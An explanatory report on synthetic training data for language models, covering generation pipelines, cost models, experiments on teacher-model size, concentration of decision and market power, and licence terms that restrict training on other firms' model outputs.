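# Synthetic data and the control of machine learning: concentration of power and community governance

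## How synthetic data is made and what kinds of power are at stake

Synthetic data is generated by a model or simulator, or made by altering existing records, and developers use it in place of data recorded from the world. Machine learning systems usually learn from a great many examples, and recorded examples are often scarce, expensive, private or under copyright. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, trace attempts to simulate missing data back to the 1970s. The practice spread quickly once large generative models came onto the market, because developers could then use a model to generate examples without building special tools or knowing the subject well.

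Some language models now learn from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of synthetic text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning. Four of the six models learned from a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing a training mix of 20 trillion for Arcee. Developers who publish figures this exact usually do so by choice. European Union rules require providers to list synthetic data in a public summary of their training content, but the summary gives sizes only in broad ranges for each type of content, according to the European Commission's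 *General FAQ*.

Whitney and Norman (2024), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data is "gravitationally prone to consolidation of power". They reason that recorded data ties a dataset to the people who sat for the photographs or wrote the sentences, and those people can sometimes object, withhold consent or point out a mistake. Generating the data loosens that tie. The developer then decides what the examples look like, and the people whom the finished system will judge lose one of their few opportunities to intervene.

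Whitney and Norman argue from two cases, one about artificial faces for testing facial recognition and one about consent in American privacy enforcement. The paper proposes a way synthetic data could concentrate power, but it doesn't measure how much power anyone gained in either case. Whitney and Norman also allow that communities could avoid this concentration by generating synthetic data about themselves and governing its use.

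### Three ways of making it

The oldest method alters existing records. A developer who wants a vision system to cope with bad cameras makes blurred, darkened and cropped copies of each photograph. The text equivalent can be just as mechanical. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers took web pages and appended questions about them, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, with answers computed by a program. These additions contain no information beyond what is in the original page, but they give a model trained on them practice at extracting it.

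A developer can also build records by rule or simulation. Whitney and Norman give the example of money laundering, where banks cannot readily share real transactions. Researchers instead write a program in which simulated agents move money around, and use the resulting ledger as training data. The data can only be as good as the designer's idea of how launderers behave, so Whitney and Norman doubt that anyone can draw conclusions about the real world from it. This objection is much weaker when rules fully define the subject, as in geometry. Google's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems from 100 million synthetic proofs, and a proof's validity does not depend on who or what wrote it. Driving falls between these cases. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) cites the digital copy of San Francisco's streets in which Waymo tests its cars on situations too rare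 or dangerous to stage.

The third method, sampling from a generative model, now dominates work on language models. A developer prompts an existing model, called the teacher model, and its output is used to train a student model. The *K2-Horizon* developers sent about 250 million mathematics problems to two teachers, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and obtained over 1.2 trillion tokens of worked reasoning. Both teachers are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, subject to a licence.

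These methods overlap. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes using a model to rephrase ordinary web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Each rephrased page is both an altered record and a model's output. For questions of power, the label matters less than the data lineage, the record of which sources and steps produced a dataset. Whitney and Norman insist that even rule-built data usually comes from data about real people: software that assembles an artificial face feature by feature often starts from scans of real faces.

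### From a task to a trained model

Most language-model developers follow roughly the same sequence when they sample from a teacher model. The programming exercises in *K2-Horizon* are a useful example because the developers published so much of the procedure. The first step is to choose a task. The team wanted its models to reason about code but had no large stock of programming problems to start from, so it set out to make one. In a company, the product or research team usually makes this choice, working to the organisation's deadline.

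Next the developers pick seed examples, human-written items that go into the prompt to guide the output. Here each prompt paired one of 1,304 textbook algorithms with 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, drawn at random from a public collection. A single seed can override the other instructions in the prompt. One practitioner, who was generating test prompts about different social identities, told Kapania and colleagues in an interview that "all the responses were about tacos" because one seed mentioned Mexican food.

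Outsiders sometimes influence which seeds developers use. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of those articles come from a list of "vital" topics that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. The volunteers therefore determined much of what these models would know, though they made the list for other reasons.

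The third step is prompting the teacher. A model that receives the same request repeatedly gives much the same answer, so developers vary the request. For the programming exercises, the *K2-Horizon* team varied the difficulty, the vagueness of the wording, the field of application (one of 90) and much else. In a set of mathematics dialogues, it gave the simulated tutor a random persona with a profession, skills, hobbies and a location. PleIAs and its partners varied six attributes, including a "user profile", and made a fifth of their queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the student would not learn to answer everything with confidence. Each of these lists reflects someone's idea of what kinds of people exist and how a machine should talk to them.

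Kapania and colleagues found that practitioners mostly chose as teacher whichever model was newest or available inside their organisation. Yet patterns in a teacher's output pass into the data. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73 per cent of the K2 programming tasks with "Good luck!", and the developers removed the phrase. Subtler patterns of assumption or emphasis presumably pass into the data in the same way and are much harder to find.

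The developers then filter the generated data. In *K2-Horizon*, the team made five passes over 57 million code files and dropped tasks that broke off or ran too long. This left 259 million tasks, an acceptance rate (the share of generated items that survive the checks) of about 91 per cent. The team did not run the code that the teacher wrote in answer to those tasks. It argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, which strict checking would discard. The team was stricter where checking was easy. For exercises in following instructions, such as keeping to a word limit, it kept a response only if a program confirmed that the response met every condition.

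The people Kapania and colleagues interviewed mostly validated data by scrolling through samples, which they called "eyeballing", and several said that even this gave way to pressure to produce more data. The study interviewed 29 people in the United States in mid-2024, so it may understate what careful teams do now. The K2 developers, for instance, measured repetitiveness by how well their text compressed, and still counted reading random documents among their most valuable practices.

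Training the student also requires choosing the proportions of the data mix. The *K2-Horizon* team compared three candidate mixes by training small models on each and extrapolating to predict a full-size model's average score on 13 benchmarks, or standard tests. The mix with the most web text had the highest predicted score. All three mixes contained 5 per cent multilingual text, so the comparison could not show how much of any language other than English the models should learn. The developers set that share separately, at about 7 per cent.

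Evaluation is the last step, but the mixing experiment shows that the tests also shape the data. Whoever chooses the benchmarks decides what counts as an improvement. Models increasingly score test answers as well. Kapania and colleagues describe teams that use one model to write the test questions and the same or a similar model to score the answers, which can hide a fault common to both.

At nearly every step, then, someone who works for the developer makes the decision. More people handled human-made data (text, images or records that people produced themselves), from website owners to data vendors to paid annotators. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, observe that with synthetic data the generators, processors and trainers are the same people. This slightly overstates the overlap, since DatologyAI curated all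 of the pre-training data for Arcee's model and the two firms shared the decisions, though both were in the business of building the model.

### The people around a dataset

Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, set out a matrix that matches each stage of building a dataset with the people it can harm. Whitney and Norman take five roles from it. The curator is the person or organisation that decides what goes into the dataset. The annotator labels the items, often as outsourced labour. The data subject is the person whose information the dataset contains, the copyright holder may have exclusive rights over some of the material, and the model subject is the person about whom the trained system makes decisions. One person can fill several roles. For example, a photographer whose self-portrait helps to train a face-matching system, and who later walks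 past that system at an airport, is a data subject, a copyright holder and a model subject.

Generation changes some of these roles much more than others. A teacher model takes over part of the annotator's work. The data subject becomes hard to see, because a generated medical record has no patient, even though the teacher could write it only because it had learned from text about real patients. In the interviews by Kapania and colleagues, one specialist in responsible AI described the link from a person to their data to a training set as among the most effective openings for participation or redress. Generation weakens that link. The model subject's role doesn't change in a comparable way, since an applicant refused a loan by a system is just as real when the system learned from invented applicants. The term "affected community" covers both kinds of subject, meaning a group whose members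 appear in a dataset or are likely to be affected by systems that learn from it.

Synthetic data expands the curator's role, because a curator can specify what the data will contain as well as select from what people have already said and done.

### Market power and decision power

In writing on synthetic data, "consolidation of power" can refer to market power or decision power. Market power is a firm's ability to limit what its competitors can build or charge. Decision power, which is at issue between a dataset's curator and the people affected, is the ability to decide what the dataset contains, how people appear in it and what it is used for.

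Whitney and Norman are mainly concerned with decision power. They trace many of the risks they describe to the "centralized decision-making nature" of synthetic data. Even a hundred small curators could each decide in this centralised way. Kapania and colleagues also discuss market power. Synthetic data should help small companies because they no longer need huge collections of their own, but they then depend on the large technology firms that supply almost all the teacher models.

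In *K2-Horizon*, a university laboratory used freely downloadable teacher models to build a model that, according to its developers, ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open-weight rivals of the same period. It also beats GPT-5.6 Terra, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test of tool use, though it trails on expert-level science. The laboratory then gave away the weights, pre-training data and code. If market power means being able to keep others from building competitive systems, this case is evidence of less market power, even though OpenAI and Alibaba supplied the teachers.

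The developers kept decision power. They wrote the list of attributes used to create the personas, and they chose the templates, filters and benchmarks. Using a cheaper teacher model does not give the people whom the personas resemble, or the people affected by the model's decisions, any say in those choices. Publication helps somewhat, since outsiders can inspect the choices and, if they have the computers, rerun the pipeline with different ones to make another model, though they still have no say over the original.

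A new curator may, however, have different priorities from the old ones, which counts in favour of competition. The Abu Dhabi team prepared 512 billion tokens of Arabic, more than for any other language in its multilingual collection except French, and built the models' vocabulary to handle Arabic well. An Arabic speaker may well be better served by this laboratory than by a larger one elsewhere. The team prepared 17 billion tokens for Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined, no doubt partly because less text in those languages is available online. Entry by new firms can therefore change whose preferences prevail, and some communities will gain, but their gains depend on the curator's sympathies and could disappear when those change.

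Conversely, a dominant company could give an affected community a binding vote over a dataset without losing any of its power over competitors.

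## What it costs to generate training data at scale

A firm can turn synthetic data into market power if it generates better data than its competitors, or similar data for less money. Large AI companies seem well placed to do both. They own the strongest teacher models, including some they have not released, and the computers to run them on a huge scale. They also have automatic checkers, which accept or reject items without human review, and test environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program checks whether it succeeded. Their staff know from experience which outputs to discard.

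A smaller developer can rent or download some of these inputs. How much the large firms' advantage matters depends on which inputs account for most of the cost.

### A formula for the cost

Suppose a developer wants to finish with N usable items, such as mathematics problems with worked answers. A simple formula gives the cost:

total cost = F + N(p + v)/a

F is the fixed cost of designing the prompts, building the checker and running trials, which the developer pays once however many items it makes. Each item costs p to generate and v to check, whether it is accepted or rejected, so the formula divides by the acceptance rate, a. If one third of items are accepted, the developer pays to generate and check three items for every one it keeps.

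With illustrative values of N = 1,000,000, a = 1/3 and p = $0.002, the developer must generate 3 million items. If a program checks each one for $0.001, the variable cost (everything except F) is 3,000,000 × $0.003, or $9,000. If a person checks each one for $1, it is 3,000,000 × $1.002, or about $3 million. The teacher model accounts for $6,000 in both cases. A teacher that cost half as much would save $3,000, which is a third of the first total and about a thousandth of the second. Where people do the checking, it is therefore the main expense, and a cheaper teacher barely reduces the total.

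The average cost of a kept item is F/N + (p + v)/a, and the first term shrinks as N grows. With a fixed cost of $300,000 and the same prices as before, the averages are:

| Items kept | Automatic check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30.01 | $33.01 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.31 | $3.31 |
| 100,000,000 | $0.012 | $3.01 |

Increasing output from a million items to a hundred million cuts the average cost per item by 96 per cent when checks are automatic, but by only 9 per cent when people do the checking. Size is therefore a much bigger advantage where programs can check the items, as in mathematics and code, than where people have to read each one.

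A firm that needs a lot of data can also justify spending more to build a better checker. In the example, replacing people with a program saves almost $1 per item checked. The developer who wants a million items checks 3 million, so the program saves money overall if it costs less than about $3 million to build. For a developer who wants 10,000 items and checks 30,000, the limit is about $30,000.

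Developers often combine automatic checks with human review. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA translated English documents into twelve Indian languages and used automatic checks to choose which translations to keep, while people read a sample to improve the prompts and the checks. In the worked example, having people read one item in a thousand would add only $3,000, but they would probably miss any fault too rare to appear in a sample of 3,000 items.

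### What developers have published

Technical reports usually give token counts and sometimes GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that run these models), but seldom dollar costs. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) collected figures for four openly available collections of synthetic text. These include their own, FinePhrase, and SYNTH, which PleIAs and its partners generated from Wikipedia articles.

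| Dataset | Teacher model | Tokens | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 30 |
| SYNTH | specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 50 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over 400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 880 |

At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, generating FinePhrase would cost about $29,000, which a university department could afford, and generating REWIRE would cost about $700,000. FinePhrase contains 1.35 billion items, so each would cost around $0.00002, a hundredth of the price in the worked example.

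A token from one dataset may be more useful for training than a token from another. When Niklaus and colleagues trained identical models on different datasets, the model trained on SYNTH averaged 10.0 across twelve English tests and the one trained on REWIRE 13.5, compared with 13.8 for a good collection of ordinary web text. The best version of FinePhrase, mixed with web text, reached 17.2. SYNTH did much better in *It's All Training*, by PleIAs and its partners, where a 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 11 to 17 points. The two groups used different tests and lengths of training, so a buyer would learn rather little from comparing datasets by price per token.

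The cost of larger developers' synthetic data can only be estimated roughly, from the volumes they publish. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the synthetic tokens DatologyAI generated for Arcee included about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. At FinePhrase's rate, 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 GPU-hours, or roughly half a million dollars at the same rental price. At REWIRE's rate, they would take 7 million GPU-hours and cost $14 million. Arcee then trained its largest model on a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA B300 processors. Cheaper data does not remove the expense of training, which keeps most organisations out of the market for large models however they obtain their text.

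NVIDIA has far more money than Arcee, but it still used other developers' models as teachers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it used mostly open-weight Qwen3 models from Alibaba. To produce graduate-level science questions, it started with about 14 million advanced documents and ran 9 million of them through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It ultimately trained on 4.3 million questions with reasoning and answers, totaling about 32 billion tokens.

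NVIDIA has also measured how much some of this data improves a model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it added synthetic questions to a training run of 100 billion tokens, and the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Its average mathematics score rose from 87.6 to 87.9. The developers modelled the new questions on the training portions of public benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of question in such tests.

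Other leading laboratories disclose less. Niklaus and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4 among recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) says the developers of Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), Grok (xAI) and GPT-5 (OpenAI) report substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it. For agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes synthetic data as the core of the final training of Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, but says the developers published neither the datasets nor detailed methods. The public cost figures therefore come mostly from open projects that rephrase web pages, which is about the cheapest kind of generation, and probably understate what the leading laboratories spend, perhaps greatly.

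### The cost of learning how

The PleIAs project illustrates a small developer's fixed costs. *It's All Training* reports 16,044 GPU-hours for generation, of which about 6,145 went into the final corpus (more than the 4,000 in the table above). The rest, over 60 per cent, went on development. The team also made 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, and used the answers to train two smaller models, one to write questions and one to answer them with reasoning. Those smaller models then generated the corpus. The expensive Gemini calls were therefore part of F, and their cost did not rise with the size of the corpus.

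PleIAs then reused the same design to teach its models to call software tools, producing 532,000 examples from 28,428 passages. Its 600-million-parameter model scored 53.1 per cent on a standard test of tool calling, 3.9 points above FunctionGemma, a Google model made for that purpose. The PleIAs model had the advantage of more than twice as many parameters, but it was trained on about a fortieth as many tokens.

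Some of the knowledge that goes into F is now public. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models, using over 100,000 GPU-hours, to find out which mixtures of synthetic and web text work. Given enough data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy at predicting held-out text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Purely synthetic text brought no such gain. Anyone can now start with about 30 per cent rephrased text without repeating the experiments. Niklaus and colleagues also released their prompts, code and data. A large laboratory can run many more such experiments and keep the results private, but each publication narrows its lead.

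Filtering is harder to copy because the errors are hard to foresee. While preparing data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA translated web pages into English and scored them with its usual quality classifiers. After training had begun, staff noticed that advertisements and everyday chatter were getting high scores. Before releasing the dataset, they used another model to filter the translations. This removed about 10.6 per cent of the tokens and slightly improved results in an internal test. NVIDIA could find the fault and test a correction because it had people looking at the data and spare computers. Later users of the dataset therefore got cleaner data than the model NVIDIA was training at the time.

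DatologyAI argues in *BeyondWeb* that good generation depends on this sort of skill, and warns that naive methods can be very costly and achieve little. It had to rebuild its generation system because the first version was rigid and slow to experiment with. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it has a reason to describe the work as difficult. But it can also spread one fixed cost over many customers, which weakens the case for a permanent advantage. Arcee obtained trillions of tokens through DatologyAI without building a comparable system.

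### Test environments

Building an environment where an agent can practise is mostly a fixed cost. A developer who wants a model to learn to book flights must write a mock booking system, invent tasks and write a program that tests whether the right booking exists at the end. The model can then attempt the tasks thousands of times, and the program can check each attempt for almost nothing. In terms of the formula, the developer pays a large F to reduce v. Firms that train on a large scale should gain most from this, which is one of the better reasons to expect synthetic data to favour them.

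The cost of building environments is falling, however, because models can now build them too. *K2-Horizon* describes a pipeline that takes only the name of a field, such as "flight booking", and produces a working environment with multi-step tasks and verified solutions. Another collection bases its tasks on O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and uses one language model to imitate the tools and another to imitate the customer. Some versions leave out one to three necessary details, so that the agent has to ask for them.

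A university laboratory made these environments, so making them evidently does not require a large company. Their quality is less certain, because a language model that imitates a tool may accept a request that the real tool would reject, and the agent will then learn the wrong habit. Firms that run real booking systems, or can pay specialists to copy them closely, may keep an advantage in quality.

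### What practitioners said about cost and checking

Between May and August 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 American organisations about why practitioners generate data and how they check it. Nineteen were practitioners building generative AI, 15 in industry and four in universities. The other ten specialised in responsible AI and discussed three hypothetical cases that the researchers had written from the first group's accounts. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers all worked, or had worked, at a large technology company and recruited partly through their own contacts. The study is therefore good evidence of how practitioners reason but poor evidence of how common each practice is.

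Cost and speed were leading motives for using synthetic data. One practitioner could produce large amounts of advanced mathematics and science data without hiring mathematicians or scientists. Another worked on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and preferred a "cheap and dirty" automated method to having a cybersecurity expert spend up to 45 minutes obtaining one example by hand. In one organisation, dozens of teams tested models every week, and practitioners thought it impossible for people to score so many outputs. The price of the model generating the data still affected some choices. One practitioner used GPT-3.5 for simple jobs such as correcting typing errors and saved a limited quota of GPT-4 for mathematics.

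*Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, by Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, examined 52 conference papers on generating text and found the same motives. The field commonly portrays human-made data as slow and expensive to collect.

Several of the people Kapania and colleagues interviewed also hoped synthetic data would give them a competitive edge. One reasoned that every company starts with the same web pages, so synthetic data is an easy way to make a model different. This person said that even a rival who knew the exact method would fail to copy the result: "there's no way you can generate the same thing". If so, publishing the method helps small developers less than it seems to. But different data is not necessarily better, and no one needs to reproduce the data if the developer releases it along with the method.

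Practitioners were much less confident about checking the data. Most relied on the "eyeballing" described earlier. One person inspected examples every few weeks and often found that the teacher model had not followed the prompt. Another team treated items as high quality when the teacher model's confidence in them exceeded 90 per cent, though the practitioner recognised this was circular. A few asked doctors or other specialists to review small samples, or trained a model on a small batch to see whether it helped. One practitioner admitted that because of the urgency "people just don't want to do" the validation.

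Many of these teams were saving money by leaving most items unchecked. Their v is close to zero and their acceptance rate close to one only because nobody is looking for items that should fail. The mistakes may later harm others, including the people the finished system makes decisions about. Hiring reviewers does not fully solve the problem, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that researchers who did use human evaluators had no consistent measures or definitions for them to apply.

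### Whether a larger teacher gives better data

If owning the strongest teacher model were decisive, larger teachers should produce better students. Several groups have tested this by changing only the teacher and keeping the source text and student model fixed.

Kang and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to rewrite the same web pages, either in clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. They mixed up to 20 per cent of this rewritten text with ordinary web text and trained about 200 student models of 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Students trained on the 8-billion model's rewrites consistently predicted new text better than those trained on the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's rewrites worked about as well as the 8-billion model's for questions and answers, and consistently worse for encyclopaedic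 prose.

DatologyAI ran a similar comparison for *BeyondWeb* with smaller teachers. Each Llama model generated 10 billion tokens, which the team combined with 10 billion tokens of web text to train a student of 1 billion parameters. The student's average accuracy on 14 tests was 45.5 per cent without synthetic data. Teachers of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters raised it to 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 per cent, so going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added only 0.4 points.

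The team also compared four teachers from different developers. OLMo-2-7B, the weakest on general tests, produced the best training data, which scored 49.9 per cent. The method of rewriting mattered more than the choice of teacher. Plain summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 46.7 per cent, while DatologyAI's full recipe scored 50.4.

Niklaus and colleagues extended the comparison to larger students and a wider range of teachers. They used Google's Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, to turn web pages into mathematics problems. A student with 6.2 billion parameters averaged 14.4 with the smallest teacher, 16.9 with the 1-billion one, 17.1 with the 12-billion one and 16.7 with the 27-billion one. In separate tests, changing the random starting point moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the differences above 1 billion parameters mean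 little. The 12- and 27-billion teachers took 5 to 10 times as much processor time. But one complicated prompt, which asked the teacher to plan like an expert before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

The same experiments suggest that choosing a teacher model because it follows prompts more closely can be a mistake. Qwen3 1.7B followed the mathematics prompt perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while SmolLM2 1.7B finished only 68 per cent of its solutions, yet student models learned more from SmolLM2's outputs. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of those outputs. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs opened with the same word, "Problem:". A check that required complete solutions would have rejected about a third of the more useful data. A low acceptance rate can therefore result from a badly chosen check as well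 as from a bad teacher.

The three groups put the smallest adequate teacher at about 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. These estimates may differ because the groups used different prompts and measures, and Niklaus and colleagues also used different families of teacher. The largest teachers, with 27 billion parameters in that study and 70 billion in the one by Kang and colleagues, brought no consistent benefit. DatologyAI's largest Llama teacher, with only 8 billion, did better than the smaller ones, but only slightly better than the 3-billion model.

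A developer may not need a teacher model that is stronger than the student. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher with Llama 3.1 8B, which was the same size as the student and had nearly the same ability. The student still improved steadily up to 334 million synthetic tokens. Since this teacher had little extra knowledge to pass on, the result suggests that the student was gaining from seeing the same facts expressed in different ways.

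*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports experiments in training a 400-million-parameter model on a limited stock of text. Repeating the text gave an average score of 46.8 per cent, and rewriting it with a separate 1-billion-parameter teacher gave 50.3 per cent. Turning the 400-million-parameter model itself into the teacher gave a score close to the second figure. In that case the developer didn't depend on anyone else's model to write its data, though the experiment was very small by commercial standards.

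This evidence is strong for rephrasing, where the source document supplies the facts and the teacher only has to reword them. It is much less informative about tasks in which the teacher must solve a hard problem or supply the knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges that larger teachers probably have advantages in knowledge and reasoning that small ones can't match. Developers' choices are consistent with this. NVIDIA used a 30-billion-parameter model to write simple questions about science texts but the 235-billion-parameter model to reason through difficult questions, and PleIAs used Gemini before training its small teachers. A company with an unreleased model that reasons better than anything on the market could well have an advantage in such tasks that no rephrasing experiment would detect.

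Large developers might also get more out of the same data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that synthetic data helped student models with 1.5 billion parameters more than those with 300 million, though making the teacher model more capable eventually stopped helping. By contrast, Kang and colleagues projected that synthetic data becomes comparatively less useful as the student grows. They tested students of up to 3 billion parameters, and the megadocs paper tested students of up to 8 billion, so neither study can show what happens in the largest commercial models.

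### Using data that a large firm gives away

A small developer can avoid most of these costs by downloading finished data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with strengthened Korean abilities that was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of them from NVIDIA's published collections, which mix ordinary and synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that also got most of its web data from NVIDIA, including rephrased pages and synthetic questions and answers. Both teams paid almost nothing per item to generate or check the data they took from NVIDIA.

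This reduces the market power of any firm that hoped to keep competitors out by owning data. NVIDIA has a reason to give data away that a company selling access to its own model lacks, because it sells the processors on which other people train models. But the arrangement makes many small developers depend on one large one. The German team used NVIDIA's quality ratings directly, repeating the pages in the highest tier several times and leaving out the large middle tier. NVIDIA's classifiers therefore had a large influence on what a "sovereign" European model was trained on. If NVIDIA stopped publishing, these developers would keep what they had downloaded, but they would have to find the money and skill to produce the next version themselves.

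Free data can still come with conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of NVIDIA's synthetic collections must also follow the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models generated the examples.

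## Who may train on the outputs of another firm's model

Licence conditions like these are relevant both to the claim that synthetic data opens the market to newcomers and to Kapania and colleagues' reply that newcomers then depend on the large firms' teacher models. The owner of a rented teacher model sets the price and the rules, and can stop the service.

Kapania and colleagues expect outsiders to have less room to experiment as data generation becomes tied to proprietary APIs (interfaces for sending requests to a company's model), usage restrictions and unequal access to computers. They offer this as a subject for further research, and their interviews did not test it. Whether they are right depends on how well model owners can enforce their rules and whether newcomers can find other good models whose outputs they can train on.

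### What the terms allow

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with business customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions. Customers may train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, if they do not distribute or sell it, and they may fine-tune (adapt by further training) the models that OpenAI offers for the purpose. A hospital could therefore use GPT's answers to train an internal program that sends letters to the right department. A start-up that used them to train a medical chatbot for sale would be taking a risk, because the agreement does not define which models compete. OpenAI sells general-purpose models, so it could object to almost any language model that someone else offers to the public.

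Anthropic's restriction is broader. Customers may not use its services to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing model, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The clause appears in Anthropic's terms for schools, and ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, records it in Anthropic's commercial terms too. Customers also promise not to help anyone else do what the clause prohibits. Google's terms for the Gemini API similarly prohibit developing models that compete with the API.

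Customers nevertheless own what they generate. OpenAI's terms assign them any rights the company has in the output, and still did in a copy that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026. Anthropic's terms include a similar assignment. A customer can therefore own a million worked answers but not be allowed to train a rival model on them.

Open-weight models come with licences instead of service agreements, and the leading developers have relaxed these considerably since 2023.

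| Open-weight model | Licence | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Meta's own | Forbidden, except to improve Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Meta's own | Allowed, but the name of a student model that is distributed must begin with "Llama" |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, 2024) | Alibaba's own | Allowed, but the documentation of a distributed student must credit Qwen |
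| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | MIT | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentions distillation |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No special condition |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No special condition |

As the last row shows, the *K2-Horizon* team could use an OpenAI model to train direct competitors to OpenAI's products. The restriction in the business agreement covers the models that OpenAI runs as a service, and the company chose not to apply it to GPT-OSS. Owners can set different terms for different models, and they tend to apply the stricter terms to their best ones.

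### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Copyright does little to help a model's owner stop others from training on its outputs. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. Anyone can therefore probably copy a model's unedited answers without infringing copyright. Even if they were protected, OpenAI has transferred its rights in its models' answers to its customers.

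The remaining protection is contract, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that it is enough. They argue that American courts increasingly refuse to enforce contract clauses that give copyright-like protection to material that copyright does not cover, and that clauses against competition are legally weaker than clauses against harmful use. They also observed that people constantly broke such terms and that developers had at most suspended accounts in response. A developer that sued and lost would have shown everyone else that they could ignore the clause.

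A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a researcher publishes a dataset generated with GPT, and a company downloads it to train a chatbot. The company may have no agreement with OpenAI. Even if it is a customer, its agreement defines output as responses to its own requests and excludes those generated for other users. The ban on building competing models therefore seems not to cover the downloaded data. OpenAI could pursue the researcher, but that would not recover the copies already downloaded.

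A customer who directly breaks the terms takes a larger risk. OpenAI and its customers mostly waive claims against each other for lost profits, but not for breaches of the restriction on training with outputs. The agreement also caps total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for wilful misconduct, which would probably include setting up false accounts to collect training data. Most disputes go to private arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court to stop unauthorised use.

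A laboratory in Beijing with no assets in California could ignore such an order, but a California start-up would have to comply, and its investors would ask about the risk long before anyone sued. The terms therefore probably restrain law-abiding newcomers more than they restrain large foreign rivals, even though companies usually cite those rivals to justify the terms.

### Control over access

A model's owner can stop supplying a customer without first winning in court. OpenAI can suspend service for a breach of its terms, without notice where it reasonably has to. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic can suspend access without liability. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude models from Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. In August it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Neither case depended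 on proof that someone had trained a rival model, but both show how quickly a business can lose access to a model that another firm supplies.

Limits on use are easier to get round. OpenAI's agreement bans customers from evading its rate limits and from trading API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Just Security put the number of accounts at about 24,000, an average of some 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer could easily exceed. A cap low enough to stop this would also have stopped many paying users. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that companies have had mixed success in detecting misuse, and that every added check makes their products harder to use.

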